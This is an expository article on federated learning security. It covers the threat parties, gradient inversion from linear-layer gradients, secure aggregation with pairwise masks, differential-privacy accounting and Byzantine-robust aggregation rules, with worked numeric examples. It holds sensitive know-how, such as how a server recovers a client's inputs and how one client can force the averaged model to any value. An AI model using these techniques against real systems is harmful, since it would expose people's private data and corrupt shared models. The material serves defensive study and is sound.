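# Security and confidentiality in federated learning: attacks, defences and the need for continual updates

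## Federated learning, the parties in it and what each could attack

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. Each owner, called a *client* (such as a phone, a hospital or a bank), trains the model on its own machine and sends back only an *update*, a set of numbers describing how the model should change. A coordinating party, called the *server*, merges the clients' updates into one improved model and sends it out for the next round. Security questions arise because clients compute their updates from private data, and because the server cannot look at that data to check that a client computed its update honestly.

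McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They proposed it for phones, which hold photos and typed text that would be useful for training but are often too private to collect. (The paper circulated in 2016 and appeared in conference proceedings in 2017, so it is cited with both dates.) They acknowledged that the method did not fully protect privacy, writing that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". In a footnote, they warned that for a simple model built on word counts, the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words the user typed.

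Some later papers are less careful about what updates can reveal. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) states in its background section that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users", although its introduction lists gradient leakage among the threats.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by researchers from 25 institutions, divide a round into five steps:

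1. The server picks some of the available clients. A phone might count as available only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends them the current model weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and a program to run.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and computes an update.
4. The server collects and combines the updates, and may give up on slow devices once enough others have reported.
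5. The server applies the combined update to the model, and the next round starts from there.

Avent and colleagues say that training on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each round.

The combining step is usually a weighted average. Suppose $K$ clients take part, client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and together they hold $n$. Write $F_k(w)$ for the average error that a model with weights $w$ makes on client $k$'s data. In the simpler of the two schemes that McMahan and colleagues describe, FedSGD, each client computes its gradient $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, which shows for every weight how the error responds to a small change in it. The server then takes one step of size $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the average error:

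$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

In the other scheme, FedAvg, each client starts from $w_t$, takes several such steps by itself, $w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta \nabla F_k(w^k)$, and returns the weights it ends up with. The server averages those:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

If every client takes exactly one step over all its data, the two formulas give the same result. Clients take extra local steps to reduce communication. In experiments, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with ordinary synchronised training. FedAvg has since become the most widely used rule.

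In a toy example, two clients train a model with a single weight, currently 0, to predict the numbers they hold. Client A has 30 numbers averaging 2, and client B has 10 averaging 6. The error is half the squared distance, so each client's gradient is the weight minus the client's own average, which is −2 for A and −6 for B. A holds three quarters of the data, so the average gradient is 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × (−6) = −3, and with a step size of 0.5 the new weight is 1.5. Under FedAvg with two local steps, A moves from 0 to 1 to 1.5 and B from 0 to 3 to 4.5. Their weighted average is 2.25, which is closer than 1.5 to the best value for the pooled data, 3.

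Even this small example shows both a confidentiality problem and a security problem. The server knows that the weight was 0, so it can work out B's private average from B's gradient. Nothing stops B from lying, either. If B returns 100 under FedAvg instead of the correct 4.5, the shared weight jumps to about 26. A real model has thousands or millions of weights, which makes it much harder, though not obviously impossible, to recover private data from a gradient.

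Clients' data usually differ in kind and quantity, which complicates averaging. Suppose B's errors count four times as much, making its error curve steeper. The best joint weight is now about 4.3. But if both clients train to the end before reporting, A still returns 2 and B still returns 6, so the server still gets 3. Too much local training therefore moves the shared model away from the best joint weight.

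Averaging the weights of two good neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad one. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. The averaged model performed poorly when the two models started from different random weights, but it outperformed both when they started from the same weights. This is a good reason for the server to send every participant the same model at the start of each round.

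An honest client with unusual data may send updates much like those of a dishonest client, which complicates security. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that uneven data make it easier to corrupt a model and to work out whose records went into it.

### Phones and institutions

Federated learning can be *cross-device*, where the clients are phones or other small devices, or *cross-silo*, where they are organisations. According to Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, cross-device training can involve up to millions of clients, while cross-silo training usually involves no more than a hundred.

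The number of clients in a round matters because it affects each client's share of the average. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, one phone among 1,000 has a share of 0.1%, and one hospital among five has 20%. Avent and colleagues remark that an adversary with a single client may be insignificant in the first setting and have enormous impact in the second. But a plain average doesn't cap the size of an update, so even one phone can do damage by sending huge numbers unless the server limits them.

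How often a party takes part also affects how it can attack. A phone drawn from hundreds of millions will probably take part once or never, while a hospital takes part in nearly every round and can adjust its attack as it sees the model change.

A server can address a participating institution by name, but cross-device systems generally work without client identifiers. This helps protect privacy, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to pose as many clients. In such a *Sybil* attack, one adversary runs many fake or hijacked clients, so the 0.1% figure no longer holds. *Federated Learning* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that updates from clients under one controller tend to resemble each other, so a server that is able to check for this similarity could use it to look for such attacks.

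Device reliability affects security. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of devices to drop out of any given round, because a battery runs low or someone picks up the phone, so a server cannot treat a client as suspect just because it drops out. Secure aggregation, the family of cryptographic protocols that shows the server only the sum of the updates, must also tolerate these dropouts, which makes it more complicated.

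### Four possible attackers

*Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) divides attackers into insiders, who take part in training, and outsiders. The server and the clients are insiders. Eavesdroppers on the connection and users of the finished model are outsiders.

**The server** sees more than any other party. It receives every update in every round and, unless cryptography prevents it, can link each one to the client that sent it. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a proposal for aggregation that clients can verify, notes that the server can also weight the average towards favoured clients, drop updates from honest ones, or alter updates before averaging them. *No More Guessing* (2026) describes an attack in which the server modifies the model weights it sends out so that the returning updates reveal more, and the clients load those weights without checking them.

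**A client** sees the shared model in each round it joins but does not directly see any other client's update. In the toy example, however, client A knows that the weight went from 0 to 1.5 and that its own gradient accounts for 0.75 of that change. If it also knows how many examples B has, it can subtract its own contribution and recover B's gradient exactly. With 1,000 clients, the same subtraction gives only an aggregate of the other 999 clients' gradients, so members of a small consortium are less protected from each other than clients in a large population.

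A client can change its own data and its own update. Controlling the update directly gives it more power, because it can then ignore the prescribed training altogether. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, also describe less dramatic dishonesty, such as a client that exaggerates its computing resources to get selected or overstates its contribution to collect a reward.

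**An eavesdropper** may intercept the model the server sends out, the updates the clients send back, or both. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) defines this attacker as someone who can read messages but not modify them. An attacker who can modify them is a man in the middle. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists the man-in-the-middle attack as a separate attack on the updates.

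Ordinary encryption deals with much of the threat from outsiders. *FedPoP* (2025), a scheme for proving that one took part in training, assumes secure channels such as HTTPS, and *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022) cites encryption and identity checks as its reason for focusing on insiders. That seems reasonable where the encryption is sound. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* still counts eavesdropping as a threat, which it attributes to inadequate security on the client's side.

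**A user of the finished model** may not have taken part in training. The user chooses inputs and reads outputs but does not influence the weights. When the model runs behind an online service, the user sees only its outputs. If the model is stored on a phone, someone with full control of the device can also read the weights, according to Avent and colleagues.

These roles overlap. Someone whose phone helps train a keyboard model also types on that keyboard, so they are both a client and a user. Parties can also collude. For example, *PRoVeFL* considers a compromised server that favours manipulated updates from colluding clients.

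Any of the insiders may be *honest-but-curious* or *malicious*. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it receives, while a malicious party departs from the protocol. A guarantee against the first kind may give no protection against the second. Clients would not notice an honest-but-curious server, because they cannot observe it studying the updates it legitimately receives.

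Researchers disagree about whether to focus on honest-but-curious or malicious servers. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes the honest-but-curious server as the assumption behind most deployed systems. It sets malicious servers aside partly because clients can detect the anomalies that their manipulations leave. *No More Guessing* assumes that clients trust the server and do not check for anomalies. The two positions are compatible because detectable anomalies protect clients only if their software checks for them.

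The labels also describe behaviour better than they describe parties, because more than one label can apply to the same party. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025), for example, allows for a client that spies on the others' gradients and corrupts the model at the same time.

### What they could attack

Three things need protection: the training data, the model itself and the model's correct behaviour. The model may have cost its owner a good deal, and the owner may want to keep it confidential.

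*Gradient inversion* reconstructs training data from updates. *Membership inference* determines whether a particular record was in the training data. This alone can be damaging, since membership in the data from a rare disease study, for example, reveals the diagnosis. *Property inference* recovers facts about the data as a whole, such as the fraction of records with some sensitive attribute.

*Poisoning* corrupts the model through false data or false updates. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature. *Model extraction* copies a model by querying it. An *adversarial example* is an input altered so that the trained model gets it wrong.

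The right-hand column of the table gives the nearest heading in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Attack class | At risk | Server | Client | Eavesdropper | User of the finished model | Nearest NIST heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient inversion | Training data | Yes, from each update | Weakly, from changes in the shared model | Yes, without encryption | No | Data reconstruction (partial match) |
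| Membership and property inference | Training data | Yes | Yes | Yes, without encryption | Yes | Membership inference; property inference |
| Poisoning | Correct behaviour | Yes | Yes | No | No | Availability, targeted and model poisoning |
| Backdoors | Correct behaviour | Yes | Yes | No | Can only trigger an existing one | Backdoor poisoning; model poisoning |
| Model extraction | The model | Already has the model | Already has the model | Can copy it in transit, without encryption | Yes, by queries | Model extraction |
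| Adversarial examples | Correct behaviour | Yes, if also a user | Yes, if also a user, with the weights to help | Intercepted weights help | Yes | Evasion |

The row on model extraction looks odd because, in the standard arrangement, every client receives the weights in order to train and can copy the model by keeping the file. Extraction by queries is a threat only from people who never had the weights.

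Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by three goals. An *availability* attack makes a system useless to others, an *integrity* attack makes it produce the errors the attacker wants, and a *privacy* attack leaks restricted information. Attacks on correct behaviour therefore fall under availability or integrity, and attacks that leak the training data or the model fall under privacy. They also link model poisoning closely to federated learning, where clients have a direct way to carry it out. A note dated 3 June 2025 on the web page for NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports an error on page x, which contains the index of attacks on predictive systems, so the table follows the section headings in the body of the document.

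The match is imperfect on two rows. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time, because the attacker has to add the trigger to an input. Avent and colleagues describe a backdoor that doesn't require control of the test inputs. A client trains the model to label all green cars as birds, and any unaltered picture of a green car then triggers the backdoor.

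The larger gap concerns gradient inversion. The NIST taxonomy has a heading for data reconstruction, but its privacy section covers only leaks from a model already in use, whatever the training method, so it leaves out attackers who read the updates during training.

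## Proofs about what model updates reveal and how leakage can be limited

In the toy example, the server could work out client B's average from a gradient that was a single number. A larger model's gradient has far more numbers to work through, but each one also gives the server information about the client's data. With one very common type of layer, the server can recover a client's training example exactly if the client trained on only that example.

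### The leak in a linear layer

A *linear layer*, also known as a fully connected layer, is a row of neurons that each receive the whole list of input numbers $x$. A neuron multiplies the inputs by its own weights $w$, adds up the results and adds a *bias* $b$, a constant that training also adjusts. Its output is $a = w \cdot x + b$. Write $\ell$ for the model's error on the example and $\delta = \partial \ell / \partial a$ for the neuron's *error signal*, which measures how the error responds to a small change in the output. The chain rule then gives

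$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \delta\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \delta.$$

The client sends the server both the weight gradient and the bias gradient for the layer. If the server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient, the error signal $\delta$ cancels and the input $x$ is left. With input (2, 5) and an error signal of 0.3, the weight gradient is (0.6, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.3, so the division returns (2, 5). The server doesn't need to guess anything or know the structure of the rest of the model. This method fails only if the error signal is zero at every neuron in the layer.

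*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) extended this to stacks of linear layers. The bias gradient gives the error signal at one layer. Since the server knows the weights, it can use that signal to compute the one at the previous layer, divide again, and repeat until it recovers the original input. The proof requires a bias in at least one layer, with only linear layers before it, and a non-zero error signal at each of these layers.

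Image models rarely start with a linear layer, but many end with one. Dividing that last layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients recovers the layer's input, a processed summary of the image. Geiping and colleagues point out that this summary usually still contains some information about the image.

Clients normally train on several examples at once, which mixes the gradients. Suppose the client adds a second input, (4, 1), with an error signal of 0.1:

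| Input | Error signal | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 0.3 | (0.6, 1.5) | 0.3 | (2, 5) |
| (4, 1) | 0.1 | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.1 | (4, 1) |
| Both together | | (1.0, 1.6) | 0.4 | (2.5, 4.0) |

The server now gets (2.5, 4.0), which is three quarters of one input plus one quarter of the other. Averaging the gradients instead of adding them gives the same result, because it halves both the numerator and the denominator.

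A mixture like this still reveals information about the inputs, although *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks, counts it as a failed attack. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, show that every neuron's ratio is an *affine combination* of the inputs, meaning a mixture whose proportions add up to 1, though some may be negative. Another neuron in the same layer might have error signals of 0.3 and −0.1 for the two inputs, which gives a ratio of (1, 7). Both ratios lie on the straight line through (2, 5) and (4, 1), so the server can compute that line and only has to find where on it the two inputs lie.

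This makes the search much smaller when inputs are large. Eight colour images of 32 by 32 pixels contain 24,576 unknown numbers. If enough neurons give independent ratios, the server can describe the same images with 56 unknown numbers.

Sometimes the mixture contains only one input. Many networks follow a linear layer with a *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative outputs with zero and so blocks the error signal of any input that produced one. If only one input's signal gets through at a neuron, that neuron's ratio is an exact copy of that input. *Concealing Sensitive Samples against Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (2022) describes how very large ReLU networks can expose single examples in this way. Bouros and Liavas also cite an attack called SPEAR, which uses the pattern of blocked signals to recover exact copies of whole batches when the layer sizes are favourable and there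 are enough zeros.

### Two theorems about whether the data are recoverable

If a server can't recover a client's data by division, it has to search for them. It starts with made-up data, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until that gradient matches the client's. This can identify the real data only if no other data produce the same gradient.

*SoK*, a review of gradient inversion by Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), gives a theorem for cases where different data produce the same gradient. Let the model have $p$ parameters (its weights and biases), and let the client's batch contain $B$ examples of $D$ numbers each. If $p < B \times D$, some change $\Delta$ to the data leaves the gradient exactly the same. The single-weight model is a small example, in which the server has one equation and two unknowns. Its gradient depends only on the average of the client's data, so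 a client holding 1 and 3 sends the same gradient as a client holding 0 and 4.

The proof doesn't fully establish the theorem. It replaces the gradient function with a linear approximation near the real data, and the exact gradient may change even where the approximation stays constant. A standard result in topology supports a weaker version. A continuous function can't map a space one-to-one into a space with fewer dimensions, so some different datasets must share a gradient, although a particular client's dataset might not share its gradient with any other.

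*Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates Geiping's result as a uniqueness theorem, under which two different inputs to a fully connected network with non-zero error signals never give the same gradient. This version omits the condition about the bias and is false without it. One counterexample is a network with no biases that multiplies its input by 1, applies a ReLU and multiplies by 1 again. If the target is 4 and the error is half the squared distance between output and target, the inputs 1 and 3 both give the gradient (−3, −3). Adding a bias to the first neuron separates them, because the gradient for the bias is −3 for the input 1 and −1 for the input 3.

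With the bias restored, the two theorems don't conflict, because they never apply to the same case. The uniqueness theorem covers a single input of $D$ numbers. The first linear layer has at least one weight for each of those numbers, plus a bias, so the number of parameters $p$ is always greater than $D$. Du's theorem applies only when the data outnumber the parameters.

Most realistic cases lie between them. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model with 4,902,090 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. A batch of 128 digit images contains 100,352 numbers, so there are about 48 equations for every unknown, and it would take more than 6,000 images to reach Du's limit. Fewer images are needed when they are larger. For a model with 5 million parameters, 34 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels are enough.

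Fan and colleagues conclude that with so many equations, the solution is very probably unique. This is plausible but not proven, since many of the equations may be redundant or reduce to zero equals zero. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) improves on this count by treating reconstruction as a series of linear systems, one per layer, and measuring how far each falls short of having enough independent equations.

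Even a unique answer can be hard to find. Fan and colleagues work out a condition under which each step of the search brings the invented data $x'$ closer to the real data $x$. Let $\mu$ measure how strongly the search direction points towards $x$, and let $L$ limit how large that direction can be relative to the remaining distance. With step size $\eta$, the squared distance shrinks at each step by at least the factor

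$$1 + \eta^2 L - 2\eta\mu,$$

which is below 1 only if $0 < \eta < 2\mu/L$. If $\mu$ is 1 and $L$ is 100, for example, the step size must be below 0.02, and even the best choice, 0.01, guarantees only a 1% reduction per step. On a real model, Fan and colleagues found the permitted range to be very small and erratic. They blame the noisy images that earlier attacks produced on poor searching rather than on the existence of several solutions.

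Relying on the difficulty of this search as a defence is risky because nobody has proved that the search must be hard. A better algorithm could make it easy without any change to the federated system. Du's and Fan's experiments led to opposite conclusions about how well such searches work under realistic conditions.

Du and colleagues also prove a theorem about FedAvg, where the client takes several steps before reporting. The server sees only the total change, so if it treats that change as a single gradient, the later steps distort its estimate. In the toy example, client B moved the weight from 0 to 3 to 4.5 with a step size of 0.5. A server that assumes one step divides 4.5 by 0.5 and infers an average of 9, when the true average is 6. A server that knows B took two steps can model both and get exactly 6. Extra steps make a large network harder to invert, but part of the protection in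 the theorem depends on the attacker not accounting for them.

### Hiding each update inside a sum

The server needs only the combined update to train the model, and secure aggregation lets it compute this sum without seeing the individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a version designed for phones that became the standard starting point.

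Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 9 and do all arithmetic modulo 100, so 100 wraps round to 0. Each pair agrees on a random number, called a *pairwise mask*, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. A and B agree on 20, A and C on 71, and B and C on 46.

| Client | Private number | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 20 + 71 | 94 |
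| B | 5 | − 20 + 46 | 31 |
| C | 9 | − 71 − 46 | 92 |

The three messages add up to 217, which is 17 modulo 100, the same as 3 + 5 + 9. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. The messages reveal nothing beyond this sum, because any three numbers with the same sum could have produced them. If the clients had held 10, 7 and 0, masks of 20, 64 and 44 would have given the same 94, 31 and 92.

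A real update is a long list of numbers, and exchanging an equally long mask with every other client would require far too much communication. Each pair of clients therefore agrees only on a short *seed*, using Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which lets two parties establish a shared secret over a channel that others can read. Both clients feed the seed into a pseudorandom generator, which expands it into the same long mask.

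If phone C drops out after agreeing on its masks, the other clients' messages still contain the masks 71 and 46, and nothing cancels them. To prepare for this, every client splits its secret key into *shares* and gives one to each other client. Any $t$ shares can rebuild the key, but $t-1$ shares reveal nothing about it. When C drops out, the remaining clients send the server their shares of C's key so that it can remove the leftover masks.

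But C may only be slow. If its message of 92 arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks, the server adds back 71 and 46 and gets 209, which is 9 modulo 100, C's private number. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore also gave each client a *personal mask*, and the client splits that mask's seed into shares too. If C's personal mask is 58, C sends 50 instead of 92, and removing the pairwise masks leaves the server with 67. The survivors help to remove either a client's pairwise masks if it dropped out or its personal mask if it didn't. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the same reason for using two sets of masks.

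Bonawitz and colleagues prove that an honest-but-curious server, even one colluding with fewer than $t$ clients, learns nothing about the other clients beyond the sum of their updates. The proof uses a *simulator*, an algorithm that receives only that sum and the colluding parties' own inputs. It produces a fake record of the exchange that no efficient test can distinguish from a real one. The server therefore can't learn anything from the real record that it couldn't have learned from the sum and those inputs.

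This holds whenever clients drop out, but the server gets a result only if at least $t$ clients stay to the end. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), which proposes a faster protocol, the design with $N$ clients tolerates $D$ dropouts and $T$ colluding clients as long as $N - D > T$. With 1,000 clients and $t$ set to 600, it can lose 400 clients and withstand 599 colluders. Raising $t$ protects against more colluders but allows fewer dropouts.

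The proof also assumes that the encryption is sound and that nobody can break Diffie–Hellman. A large enough quantum computer could break it, so a server that stored today's messages might later unmask them.

More simply, a malicious server can tell some clients that C dropped out and others that C survived, and so collect both kinds of share. Bonawitz and colleagues describe a second version of the protocol in which clients sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures before releasing any shares. This version needs an extra round and a trusted registry of client identities, without which the server could invent clients. They report a security proof for this version as well, under an idealised model of the hash function.

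With 1,024 clients and about a million numbers per update, Bonawitz and colleagues report that secure aggregation makes clients send 1.73 times as much data as they would without masking. The server's work grows with the square of the number of clients, $N$. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a successor, SecAgg+, that reduces this work from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$ by having each client share masks with only a few others. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents a protocol in which each client's overhead grows much more slowly than $N$, provided that only limited fractions of the clients collude or drop out. *A Survey on Federated Analytics* (2024) describes other designs in which clients create their masks independently and the server learns only the masks' sum.

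Giving every pair of clients a truly random key in advance avoids the assumption about Diffie–Hellman. *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2026) compares schemes of this type. In one of them, with $N$ clients and at most $T$ colluders, each pairwise key is $2/(N-T)$ times as long as the update, so ten clients who expect at most two colluders need keys a quarter as long as the update. The paper notes that in practice clients could establish these keys with Diffie–Hellman, but this would bring the assumption back.

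None of these proofs limits what the sum reveals. If A and B collude with the server, they can subtract their 3 and 5 from 17 to get C's number. The theorem allows this even with $t$ set to 3, because it lets colluders learn the sum of the other clients' updates, and C is the only other client. For a keyboard model, Bonawitz and colleagues expect the server to learn that someone in the group typed a certain word, but not who. This protects users well when the word is common, but much less when it is a name or phone number that only one person would type.

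The linear layer shows the same problem. Suppose (2, 5) belongs to one client and (4, 1) to another. Secure aggregation gives the server their summed gradients, whose ratio is still (2.5, 4.0), as if one client had trained on both. If a neuron responds to only one person's input, its ratio still returns that input exactly, however many clients are in the sum. An honest-but-curious server has to wait for this to happen by chance, while a malicious one can cause it by sending out chosen weights.

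### Limiting how much one person can change

Differential privacy limits what the sum reveals. It applies to a randomised procedure $M$, such as training with added noise. Let $D$ and $D'$ be any two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain person's data and the other doesn't. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta,$$

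and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. A small $\varepsilon$ means that any output is almost as likely without the person as with them. The $\delta$ (a different quantity from the error signal above) is a small allowance for rare failures, for example one in a million. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows and whatever they later compute from the output, so a cleverer attack can't weaken it.

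Federated training usually achieves this in two steps. The first, *clipping*, scales down any update longer than a fixed limit $C$, so that no client can move the sum by more than $C$. With a limit of 1, the update (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The second step adds random noise to every number, typically from a bell curve whose standard deviation is a multiple $z$ of $C$, to hide a change of size $C$.

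Clipping alone doesn't stop the linear-layer attack. Clipping divides the weight gradient and the bias gradient by the same number, so their ratio is still (2, 5). Noise changes the ratio. If it turns the weight gradient (0.6, 1.5) into (0.7, 1.3) and the bias gradient 0.3 into 0.2, the server gets (3.5, 6.5) instead of (2, 5).

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. If $D$ and $D'$ differ by a single record, such as one text message, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 protects one message. For someone who contributed 100 messages, the bound allows an $\varepsilon$ of up to 100, which is no meaningful protection. On phones, clipping the whole update protects the person, because the update contains everything that person contributed. A hospital's update covers thousands of patients, so clipping the whole update protects the hospital. The hospital can protect each patient with less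 noise by grouping all of a patient's records and clipping each patient's contribution separately during training.

Who adds the noise determines whom people have to trust. Take 10,000 clients, a clipping limit of 1 and a $z$ of 10:

- If the server adds the noise, the sum gets noise of size 10 and the average gets 0.001. The finished model is protected from its users, but the server sees the data before adding the noise.
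- If each client adds enough noise to protect its own update, nobody has to trust the server. But 10,000 separate noises of size 10 add up to about 1,000, so the average gets 0.1, a hundred times as much.
- If the clients combine noise with secure aggregation, each can add noise of only 0.1. Together these make 10 again, and the server never sees an update with so little noise on it.

The privacy of the combined approach depends on the other clients. If half of them collude with the server, they can subtract their own noise, and the remaining noise falls from 10 to about 7. Noise is also lost when clients drop out, so a careful design adds extra.

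Du and colleagues write that stopping gradient inversion often requires so much noise that the model's accuracy drops severely, and that noise added by clients also slows training.

### What epsilon means for an attacker

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. An attacker looks at the output and guesses that a certain person was in the data whenever the output falls in some set $S$. If the person really was in the data, the chance of that guess is the *true-positive rate*, $\Pr[M(D) \in S]$. If not, it is the *false-positive rate*, $\Pr[M(D') \in S]$. Putting these names into the definition gives

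$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta.$$

Since $e^1$ is about 2.72 and $e^8$ is about 2,981, the limits are as follows, ignoring $\delta$:

| $\varepsilon$ | At a false-positive rate of 1% | At a false-positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 8 | No limit from this formula (over 100%) | 29.8% |

At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, a perfect attacker barely does better than guessing. At 8, an attacker who wrongly labels only one non-member in 10,000 as a member could identify almost 30% of the real members. If the attacker accepts a 1% false-positive rate, that limit rises to 99.97%, which follows from applying the definition to the guess "not a member". These figures are upper limits, and a real attack may fall far short of them.

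A large $\varepsilon$ can still prevent reconstruction. Suppose one person's data contain a random four-digit code that appears nowhere else. Without those data, an attacker has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing the code, and an $\varepsilon$ of 8 allows that chance to rise to 29.8%. For a random 16-digit number, the starting chance is so small that multiplying it by $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ hardly matters, and the limit is roughly $\delta$. The same guarantee can therefore give almost no protection against membership inference but strong protection against recovery of a long secret.

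### Adding up the loss over rounds

Every round in which a person takes part reveals a little more about them. Simply adding up the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of each round gives a valid total, but a very pessimistic one for bell-curve noise. A better method measures the loss with another number, $\rho$. Formally, a procedure has loss $\rho$ if, for every $\alpha > 1$, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between $M(D)$ and $M(D')$ is at most $\rho\alpha$. One round with noise multiple $z$ costs $\rho = 1/(2z^2)$, and the costs of successive rounds add up:

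$$\rho = \rho_1 + \rho_2 + \dots + \rho_k, \qquad \varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With a $z$ of 10, each round costs 0.005. For a $\delta$ of one in a million, the totals are:

| Rounds the person takes part in | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 14.3 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 102.6 |

Summing the $\varepsilon$ of each round would have given 53 after 100 rounds instead of 5.8. The square root keeps the total down while $\rho$ is small, but the privacy loss still grows with every round, and retraining on the same people's data adds to the existing total.

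Differential privacy for whole clients works better for large populations of phones than for small groups of hospitals. A phone that joins one round out of 10,000 has an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.5, while a hospital that joins every round has an $\varepsilon$ above 100. The noise also reduces accuracy more in a small group. Noise of 10 times the clipping limit, spread over 1,000 phones, changes the average by about 1% of the limit. Spread over five hospitals, it changes the average by twice the limit, which is more than any honest update could contribute. A small consortium that wants a useful model will therefore usually have to protect individual patients rather than whole hospitals.

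## Proofs about dishonest clients

Clipping stops any one client from moving the model very far, so it also limits what an attacker can do. Without a limit, one attacker can move the model in the opposite direction to everyone else's updates. For example, if nine clients send +1 and a tenth sends −19, the mean is −1. The median, the middle value after sorting, is still +1.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that every weighted average has this weakness. If the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ from the updates $V_i$, with no weight $\lambda_i$ equal to zero, a client who knows the other updates can force any result $U$ by sending

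$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

In the example, the tenth client can make the mean 50 by sending 491. Researchers use the term *Byzantine*, from distributed computing, for a client that may send anything.

### Rules that resist outliers

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two rules that treat each model weight separately. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the clients' middle value for that weight. The *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest.

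*Krum*, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one client's whole update. With $n$ clients, of whom the server expects at most $f$ to be dishonest, it works as follows:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. Score each update by adding up its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours.
3. Use the update with the lowest score.

Counting only near neighbours matters because attackers can collude. Suppose six honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, which average 4. One attacker sends 116 and an accomplice sends 20, which is then the average of all eight updates. A rule that chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others would choose 20. Krum adds up only the four smallest squared distances, so it chooses 3, which scores 10, over 20, which scores 891. *MultiKrum* averages several of the best-scoring updates instead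 of keeping one.

| Rule | Result in the example | Dishonest clients tolerated | Main assumptions of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 20 | None | |
| Median | 4.5 | Fewer than half | Honest data come from one distribution; gradients have limited variance and skew |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two at each end | 5.25 | No more than the share dropped at each end, which must be below half | Honest data come from one distribution; extreme gradients are very rare |
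| Krum | 3 | $f < (n-2)/2$ | Honest gradients come from one distribution; their noise is small compared with the true gradient |
| MultiKrum, averaging six | 4 | $f < n/2$ | None about the distribution; the error bound depends on how much honest updates differ |

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a slightly modified Krum also tolerates any $f$ below $n/2$. No rule can do better, because when half the clients are dishonest, the server can't tell which half is honest.

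These proofs cover fewer cases than the table suggests. Yin's theorem for the median requires the share of dishonest clients, plus a term that grows with the ratio of model parameters to clients, to stay below one half. This means more than four clients per parameter, or over four million clients for a model with a million parameters. The trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) therefore recommends both rules mainly for small models.

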